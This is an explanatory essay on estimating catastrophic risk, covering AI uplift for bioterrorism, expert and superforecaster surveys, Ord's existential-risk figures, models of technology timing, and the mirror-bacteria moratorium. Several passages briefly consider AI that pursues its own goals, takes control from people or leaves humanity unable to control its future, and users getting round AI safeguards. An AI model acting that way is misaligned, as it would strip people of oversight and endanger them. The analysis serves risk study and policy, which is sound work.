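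Whether AI adds more to catastrophic risk by helping trained people or beginners depends on how many people are in each group and how capable they already are. Suppose there are 100,000 trained people, of whom 1 in 10 could complete some dangerous project, and 10 million beginners, of whom 1 in 10,000 could. That makes 10,000 capable trained people and 1,000 capable beginners. If AI raised both success rates by 40%, it would add 4,000 capable trained people and 400 capable beginners. It would have to raise the beginners' success rate fivefold to add 4,000 capable beginners.

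These numbers are invented, and other numbers could reverse the answer. If nearly all the trained people could already succeed without AI, it could enable few more of them, and most of the increase might come from beginners. Long training among colleagues may also deter some would-be attackers. But a project that requires new research may be out of reach for almost every beginner, whatever advice they get. For such a risk, a trial with undergraduates could miss most of the uplift.

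Righetti thinks trials with expert teams are feasible but much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and dual-use work needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

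## Turning test results into a yearly probability

A government or AI company choosing safeguards needs to know how likely a disaster is, and it can't work that out from a test score alone. If AI helps 10% more science graduates complete a difficult laboratory task, the yearly chance of an epidemic could rise a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many graduates there are, how many want to cause harm, and what would stop them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that the links between ability and risk are too complex for a direct formula. It splits the risk into factors and asks experts how each would change as AI improves, much as analysts do for nuclear power.

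### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, took a similar approach for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. In his scenario, one person or a very small group makes a known virus and starts an epidemic with it, meaning an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people. His model multiplies six factors:

Deaths per year = people with enough money × share who could make a virus × share whom nothing would stop × yearly chance of trying × chance that the virus spreads × deaths per epidemic

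Without the last factor, the product is roughly the yearly chance of an epidemic. This is the access argument's formula with N and s broken into smaller parts.

Righetti estimated the factors from population statistics, past terrorism cases, surveys and interviews, with separate figures for people with different levels of training. For 2025, he estimated that about 89,000 people could make a virus with nothing stopping them, and that there was a 1% chance per year that one of them would release it. He estimated that about 20% of releases would start an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people on average.

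He then considered what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The first is raising the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points in a controlled trial. The second is helping them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. He estimated that crossing both would raise the number of capable people to 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

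Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges:

| Estimate | Baseline | AI crosses both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
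| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

In Righetti's estimate, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers have less training and he assumes that less-trained people are less likely to try. He also assumes that an easier method would tempt more people. Without that second assumption, the risk would rise four- to fivefold under his central values. Part of the increase therefore comes from a guess about motives, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

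Much of the uncertainty, such as how often a capable person would try, affects both columns, so the overlap between their ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. Someone who thinks would-be attackers are extremely rare would choose a low figure in each column and still expect the risk to rise several times over.

The 1.0% is a forecast for more capable AI, not an estimate of the risk in 2025. In the Active Site trial, beginners using mid-2025 models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those using only the internet, so there is no sign that those models had crossed the first threshold. Finding out whether later models have crossed it would take a new trial.

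### Why the figures don't multiply exactly

Righetti's figures don't seem to multiply correctly. A 1% chance of a release multiplied by a 20% chance of an epidemic is 0.2%, but he gives 0.15%. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but he gives about 2,000.

The difference comes mostly from how Righetti combined the factors. In his Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picked a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. He reports the median, or middle, result. The median of a product often differs from the product of the medians. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1, 4 or 5. Each has a median of 4, so the product of the medians is 16. But the nine possible products are 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 16, 20, 20 and 25, and their median is 5.

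Rounding adds to the mismatch. The figure of 2.5 million deaths also seems to be a mean, raised by rare, enormous epidemics. Righetti's range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million, which has a median of 1 million if it follows a lognormal curve (one that is bell-shaped when plotted in factors of ten).

For spending decisions, the average is more useful than the median because it gives full weight to a small chance of a huge death toll. If the simulated death tolls also follow a lognormal curve, their average is about four times their median. The average would then be roughly 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 if AI crossed both thresholds. These figures are rough because they depend on the curve's shape at the highest death tolls, where there is the least evidence.

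### From one year to a century

If the yearly chance p stays constant, the chance of at least one epidemic in 100 years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^100

A probability of 0.15% a year gives about a 14% chance over a century, and 1.0% a year gives about 63%. Across Righetti's ranges, the first result runs from 2% to 76%, and the second from 14% to near certainty.

A constant rate is unrealistic, however, because AI, the cost of laboratory work and the quality of defences will all keep changing. A first attack would probably lead governments to tighten controls. Suppose the risk is 1.0% a year for ten years, and new safeguards then bring it back to 0.15% for the other 90. The chance over the century is then 21%, compared with 63% if the risk stayed at 1.0%, so a large part of the risk depends on how long people take to respond.

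Experts don't expect a constant rate either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% afterwards. If AI progresses slowly, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%, so the yearly risk more than doubles after 2030 and then falls after 2050.

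That survey covers every way AI could contribute to a catastrophe, yet its highest figure is 10% by 2100, far below the 63% chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The respondents and assumptions were different, but the difference in death thresholds probably explains much of the gap. Righetti counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, or about one person in 800,000. His average epidemic kills 2.5 million. It would have to kill 320 times as many to reach the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and even then more than 7 billion people would survive.

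Estimating the chance of a catastrophe or extinction requires knowing how likely the very worst epidemics are. Righetti found that estimates of the average death toll, mostly 1 to 4.5 million, fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths. Those estimates come mainly from natural epidemics. Forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics that deadly were far less likely than the historical data implies.

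Severity can change separately from frequency. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps discover more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

### Asking experts for the answer directly

Researchers can ask people for the final probability instead of building a model. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

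Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already had.

When AI passes a test years early, it may be more dangerous than experts thought, or the test may be a worse guide to danger. The early pass therefore doesn't show that the risk had already risen to 1.5%. For beginners, the Active Site trial supports the explanation that the test is a worse guide, because o3 was among the models they used.

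The median expert in the study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their most advanced models closed and stopped users from getting round their safeguards, and major economies required DNA companies to screen orders and customers. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. Both figures are expert opinion rather than measurements, and the lower one doesn't apply if anyone can download an equally capable model.

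The institute later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after they learned the results of the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their forecasts of how many people would complete all three core tasks with what happened:

| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
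|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

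Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given how badly most of them had misjudged the trial. But someone who thinks the main danger is accidents or trained scientists has little reason to change their estimate because of a trial with beginners.

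Stronger results would have raised respondents' estimates more. If a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. But respondents didn't expect such results soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

Experts had therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. An analyst who corrected only one of these opposite errors could easily make the final estimate worse.

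### Where these estimates can fail

There are hardly any past cases to check the forecasts against. Computer security experts have decades of recorded attacks, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biology has no equivalent record, because sophisticated modern attacks have been so rare that their rate is effectively zero. Righetti cites a review that counted nine deaths from biological terrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019, so his model has to extrapolate from very small attacks to epidemics that kill millions.

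Motive is one of the weakest parts of the model. Dividing Righetti's 1% yearly chance of a release by his 89,000 capable people gives each person about a 1 in 9 million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. A few decades without a release can't confirm a rate that low. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but they are unlikely to publish it.

The guess about motive also affects how much AI's effect on skill adds to the estimated risk. In Righetti's model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their yearly chance of trying to 1 in a million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both brings the figure above 100,000. A company that measured skill carefully but was wrong about motive could therefore still greatly underestimate the risk.

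People are also bad at judging tiny probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once they are asked about them. A survey about epidemics asks about such events, so it could lead people to overestimate the risk. In the first round of the Active Site survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at or below 0.005% and another quarter at or above 1%, so even the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

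Agreement between forecasters can also be misleading. Righetti's reviewers read a draft of his reasoning before giving their estimates, which could have pulled those estimates toward his. He accepted this risk to get better-informed answers. He had also used the institute's 2025 survey to estimate some of his factors, and chose superforecasters who had done well in it. His 0.15%, the reviewers' 0.1% and the institute's 0.3% are therefore not independent. They also don't measure the same thing, because Righetti includes smaller epidemics but counts only those caused by lone attackers. In the later survey, the range of answers narrowed after respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, but a group can converge on a wrong answer.

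Some researchers hope to make forecasting cheaper by simulating experts with AI models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes early work in which simulated experts gave estimates close to those of human experts. But nobody has shown that either kind of estimate matches real outcomes for risks like these, and a simulation that copied the experts perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

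Finally, AI can become too capable for a test to measure before anyone has finished using that test to estimate risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. A threshold set at expert level can't distinguish that model from a much more capable successor, so forecasts tied to it soon become a poor guide. A threshold based on what people can do in a laboratory stays useful longer but costs far more to check.

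## Comparing natural and manufactured risks, and the effect of faster technology

A fair comparison of natural and manufactured risks takes more than a shared death threshold. It follows four rules:

1. Compare the same outcome, such as extinction or the death of 10% of humanity.
2. Compare the same period. A chance per year, a chance per century and a chance by 2100 are different quantities.
3. Make the same assumptions about safeguards.
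4. Show the uncertainty, either as a range or by giving the estimates of people who disagree.

Estimates of existential risk depend on assumptions about safeguards, which are easy to overlook. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 6, assuming that people will notice the dangers and act. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, he said his estimate would be about 1 in 3 if people went on mostly ignoring the risks. Two researchers who gave 1 in 6 and 1 in 3 might therefore agree about the dangers and differ only in their assumptions about the response.

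### Three assessments

Ord gave a separate estimate for each cause. Willis and colleagues, who assessed six hazards for the US government, mostly gave a direction of change instead:

| Cause | Ord: chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years | Willis and colleagues: change in risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | Steady or falling |
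| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Rising (all pandemics) |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Rising (all pandemics) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Rising |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Rising |
| AI acting against human wishes | 1 in 10 | Probably rising, by an unknown amount (all AI risks) |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | Rising |

Ord's total also includes 1 in 1,000 for other environmental damage, 1 in 50 for other manufactured risks such as a permanent dystopia, and 1 in 30 for unforeseen manufactured risks. If the causes were independent, the total risk would be about 18%, close to 1 in 6 given how much he rounded. Natural hazards contribute almost nothing to the total.

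Ord meant each figure to show the right order of magnitude and wrote that it could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that even this range is surprisingly narrow, since a researcher could spend years studying a risk like AI and still not know its order of magnitude.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord did not update his risk estimates because none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer on track for the worst scenario. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the risk had already been lower than previously thought. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last US–Russian arms treaty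 was due to expire, and funding for arms-control work was collapsing. He saw many changes affecting the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear overall increase or decrease.

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

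For three manufactured causes, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction compare with Ord's as follows:

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |

This comparison breaks two of the four rules, because Ord's estimate includes permanent collapse and dystopia and covers a period about 22 years longer. Extending the superforecasters' 1% for all causes to a full century at a constant rate would raise it only to 1.3%, so the longer period explains little of the gap. Ord's broader definition may explain more, but collapse and dystopia would have to make up nearly all of his estimate for engineered pathogens to close the 330-fold gap there. Ord and the superforecasters probably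 disagree about the risk itself.

Natural and manufactured risks are easier to compare when both are expressed as the chance of extinction by 2100. Humanity's long survival suggests that natural causes have at most a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction each year. At that upper bound, the chance over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is 0.009%. The superforecasters' median estimates for the three manufactured causes add up to about 0.46%, roughly 50 times as much. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to make the natural risk greater. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* also reports that, apart from the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts, participants did not put nuclear extinction risk below the risk from natural hazards other than disease.

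For engineered pathogens alone, however, the superforecasters' 0.01% is about the same as the bound on all natural causes. Anyone who accepts these figures has little reason to think that wider access to biotechnology is a much larger extinction risk than nature. Their reasons for worrying about it would have to be catastrophes that leave survivors, or changes since 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers asked about engineered and natural pathogens only in a separate survey, because they were concerned about spreading dangerous information. Participants therefore had less chance to argue over these answers.

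### Why the government study gave few probabilities

Willis and colleagues gave probabilities where they had evidence. They put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, for example. For nuclear war this century, they could only report that published estimates range from negligible to more than 80%.

The researchers went no further for two reasons. First, the evidence is thin, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Experts lack this evidence too, so asking them for numbers would not have helped much. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that the researchers thought ranking them by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, how it would affect lives, ecosystems, societies and human capabilities, and where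 people could intervene.

This method is better for finding ways to intervene than for dividing a budget. Someone with $1 billion to spend still has to judge whether a rising risk of unknown size deserves more of the money than a steady risk of known size.

The study's assessment of climate change also differs from Ord's. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* quotes its finding that no published study suggests a single climate event could kill 25% of humanity. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers possibilities beyond the published forecasts, including some extreme warming that he thought scientists had not completely ruled out. Readers who want documented mechanisms will prefer the government's assessment, but those who think the worst outcomes are also the least studied may keep a small probability like Ord's.

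### AI acting against human wishes

AI that acts against human wishes is a manufactured risk distinct from people using technology to do harm. It could cause a catastrophe even if nobody wanted one, so screening customers for bad motives would not reduce this risk.

Ord got his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within a century by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Someone who accepts the 20% but now thinks such a system is nearly certain to arrive this century would roughly double his estimate.

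It isn't clear what the 10% covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several possibilities, including AI that pursues its own goals, AI that tries to follow instructions but makes a catastrophic mistake, and AI that serves a power-hungry owner. Willis and colleagues add that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse. An epidemic that someone caused with AI's help could therefore appear under both AI and engineered pandemics. To avoid counting it twice, an analyst can list deliberate misuse under the weapon used and keep the AI row for harm that nobody directed an AI system to cause.

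### Judgement instead of frequencies

Astronomers can count asteroids to estimate the risk of an impact, but we have no record of AI destroying civilisations on which to base a similar estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable for governments to use. It also notes that governments have to prioritise some risks over others, and that they give little attention to alien invasion, for example.

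The spread of answers supports this criticism. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

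Discussion has not narrowed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither experts nor superforecasters changed their forecasts much during the tournament's four months of argument, although the organisers paid people for being persuasive. The wording of a question can affect estimates more than argument does. When the organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Wording probably affects experts less, but nobody knows how much less.

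The choice of experts may matter too. About 42% of the experts in the tournament, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. Studying the dangers may have drawn these experts to the movement, or they may have chosen to study the dangers because they were already worried.

Ranking a long list of risks creates another bias. Suppose ten poorly understood risks each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and each estimate independently has a one in five chance of being ten times too high. There is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one estimate is too high, in which case an overestimated risk will top the list. This bias affects manufactured risks more than asteroids because estimates of manufactured risks have larger errors.

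Track records don't yet show whom to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. This is a reason to treat the superforecasters' low figures for AI with some suspicion. But both groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no meaningful link between a person's accuracy and their view of existential risk.

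Defenders of these estimates reply that people still make a judgement about the risk when they leave out the numbers. A government that does nothing about AI has in effect decided that the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. Ord also pointed out that calling a risk "serious" is ambiguous. The word could describe the risk of about one in a million that leads people to wear a seat belt on the way to the shops, or a risk of one in ten, which calls for a different response.

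Estimating risk from frequencies also requires judgement. Counting craters can show how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but not whether anyone would survive an impact today.

Very rough numbers are sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying if the risk it addresses is at least 0.1% by 2100. For AI, Ord's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both above that threshold, so a government could buy the safeguard without deciding who is right. For engineered pathogens, Ord's 3.3% is above the threshold but the superforecasters' 0.01% is below it, so the decision depends on a disagreement that nobody has resolved. The critics' objection is strongest in cases like this.

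### State risks and transition risks

Estimates of total risk don't show whether humanity would be safer developing technology faster or slower. That depends partly on whether a danger accumulates with time.

A state risk grows with the time spent exposed to it. Asteroids are the standard example, since every year without a defence is another chance of being hit. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, however long that takes. Building the first AI system that could take control from people might carry some risk, and waiting 50 years to build it would not by itself increase that risk. Bostrom called transition risks "step risks" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

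Moving quickly helps with a state risk if the new technology ends the exposure. For a transition risk, delay helps if people use the time to prepare. Fifty years without any safety work would not change q.

The access argument describes a state risk, because each year brings another chance that someone will cause a catastrophe. Faster technology adds years of exposure if it spreads this ability sooner and removes them if it brings a good defence sooner, and the same AI system might do both.

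### What a 50-year delay costs

Suppose a new technology would end all natural extinction risk but carries a transition risk of its own. Delaying it by 50 years leaves humanity exposed to nature for 50 more years. Using the 1 in 870,000 bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the added risk is

50 / 870,000 = 0.0000575, or about 0.006 percentage points

Considering only extinction risk, delaying the technology is worthwhile if it reduces manufactured risk by more than the natural risk faced during the delay. If the technology carries a 10% risk of extinction, cutting it to 9.99% would be enough.

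The answer depends on the bound as well as on the manufactured risk. For *Homo sapiens* alone, the rate that natural risk almost certainly doesn't exceed is about 1 in 14,000 a year, which makes the cost of the delay 0.36 percentage points:

| Manufactured risk without the delay | Share the delay must remove, at 1 in 870,000 a year | Share the delay must remove, at 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
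| 10% (Ord's estimate for AI) | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' estimate for AI) | 1.5% | 94% |

In three of the four cases, a delay is worthwhile even if it removes only a modest share of the manufactured risk. In the fourth, it would have to remove almost all of that risk. But the fourth case pairs a low estimate of manufactured risk with a very cautious upper limit on natural risk, and the true natural rate is probably far lower. Few technologies would end natural risk completely, so delaying one also gives up less protection.

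The calculation leaves out other manufactured risks, which can easily outweigh the natural ones. At Ord's rate of 1 in 1,000 a century, nuclear war adds 0.05 percentage points over 50 years, nearly nine times as much as natural risks. Engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30 a century, add about 1.7 points, nearly 300 times as much. The delay has to achieve far more to be worthwhile if the technology would have ended these risks, but it reduces them too if the technology would have made them worse, for instance by helping more people to design pathogens. This effect alone can therefore determine whether the delay is worthwhile, and nobody has measured it well. The calculation also assumes that everybody waits, but if only careful developers do, less careful ones may develop the technology first.

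It also leaves out the lives the technology would have saved and its other benefits. About 60 million people die each year, or 3 billion over 50 years at that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the technology would have saved a tenth of them. The delay would then lead to 300 million deaths, equal to 3.75% of a population of 8 billion. For someone who counts only the lives of people alive during the delay, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 3.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. That is more than 600 times the figure based on natural extinction alone. A much smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counts the many generations that extinction would prevent.

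### Whether faster growth can make humanity safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell model how the speed of technological progress affects the chance of catastrophe. They find that faster progress can raise the yearly risk for a while and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

One reason faster progress can lower total risk is that humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose society has to pass through a stage that carries a risk of 0.1% a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total falls to 4.9%.

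The other reason is that richer people buy more safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. In the model, the yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as some kinds of pollution have in countries that became rich. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

The model's key assumption is that danger depends mainly on how advanced technology is, and only to a limited extent on how fast it is changing. If doubling the speed also left regulators and safety researchers too little time, and the yearly risk tripled to 0.3%, the total risk over the 50-year stage would be 14% and the slower route would be safer. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that a strong enough effect like this, or bad enough policy, would reverse their result. Their result also requires the yearly risk to eventually fall far enough. If it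 stayed at 0.1% forever, catastrophe would eventually be almost certain at any speed.

Whether the risk will fall that far is what the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest form, every century that humanity survives is worth one unit, and every century carries the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

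V = (1 − r) / r

If r is Ord's 1 in 6, V is 5 centuries. If r is 1%, V is 99 centuries. Now suppose people halve the risk for this century only. At 1 in 6, this adds 1/12 to the chance of survival, and surviving is worth 6 centuries (this one and an expected 5 more), so the gain is half a century. At 1%, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival, and surviving is worth 100 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. The gains are equal because when the risk is higher, halving it adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is proportionally shorter.

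The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose r is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 units, and halving this century's risk gains about 833. Writers who claim both that present risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable must therefore assume what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there.

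Ord thinks something like it is true. A risk of 1 in 6 per century can't continue for many centuries, so either humanity lowers it or suffers an existential catastrophe. A long future would therefore require lower risk, but that doesn't make lower risk likely. Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting risk to fall so steeply and stay low weak. His doubts weaken the case for hurrying, which depends on reaching a lasting period of low risk. They don't undermine the case for protecting people alive today, who would gain from a safer century whatever came later.

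### How much risk to accept for the benefits

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. In his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to run AI before stopping, which ends both the growth and the risk.

One more year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). Jones starts from a value of about six times, and it rises as people get richer. How long society should continue then depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal:

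| How extra consumption loses value | When to stop | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling is worth as much as the last) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (each doubling is worth half as much as the last) | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4% |

The growth and the yearly risk are the same in both rows. People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether to accept a one in three chance of extinction if they disagree about how much better life is for the very rich. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does.

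His model assumes that society can stop when it chooses and keep what it has gained. If AI developers can't coordinate, or if dangerous systems remain in use after progress stops, the safe choice may be to stop earlier or not to start.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) concentrates on longer life. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and he supposes that superintelligence could defeat ageing. If an average person has 40 years left, and a successful transition would raise that to 1,400, the gamble increases their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

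1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. The limit would be 50% if success only doubled the remaining 40 years, and 9% if it added four years.

Bostrom argues that waiting can be better than either going ahead now or never going ahead, so he doesn't recommend rushing at a 97% risk. If safety improves with time, the best course in many versions of his model is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full use. Safety work may be most productive during that pause, because researchers have the real system to study. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

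His other key assumption is a moral one, that only the interests of people who already exist count. Counting everyone who might live later gives a very different answer. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Reflective Altruism), Thorstad cites an earlier argument by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. That implies a future of about 10 million billion lives. With so many lives at stake, even a long delay would be worthwhile if it made the transition very slightly safer. Thorstad considers such estimates far too high, again because they assume that risk will become and remain very low.

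These models mostly vary the speed of progress in AI, or in technology as a whole. Governments can also influence which abilities arrive first and who gets them. Ord gives the example of better indoor air filtration, which protects people from new diseases without helping attackers. Developing it sooner shortens the time people are exposed to a state risk, and does not require speeding up the spread of dangerous abilities.

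## Limiting who can make dangerous things

Before anyone could cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen, somebody would have to do the research that makes it possible. The attacker would then need advice and materials, and would have to avoid attracting attention. Research funders, AI companies, DNA suppliers and the police can each intervene at one of these points. Most of their controls lower N in the access argument, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. They also take time, money or privacy from honest researchers, who vastly outnumber attackers.

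### Research that scientists agree not to do

Mirror life is the clearest recent case of scientists trying to prevent an invention altogether. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed DNA. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

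In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had earlier hoped to make mirror cells themselves, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect it. If it could also find enough food outside the laboratory, it might infect people, animals and plants on a huge scale, and nobody would know how to remove it from the environment. Much of this is inference, since there is no mirror bacterium to test. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away, so there was still time to prevent it.

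They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that the danger was not real. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Chan and colleagues note that these molecules could make medicines more stable and less likely to provoke an immune reaction, so avoiding mirror bacteria holds medicine back fairly little.

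Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Scientists still disagree about how early the research should stop, because some intermediate steps have medical uses. In July 2026, the UK government's progress report *UK Biological Security Strategy* listed advances in mirror biology among the longer-term dangers. The recommendations are not binding, but they may still work because making mirror life would take many specialists years of expensive work, and those specialists depend on funders and employers who can refuse to support it. A government that wanted to make mirror life in secret could ignore the recommendations.

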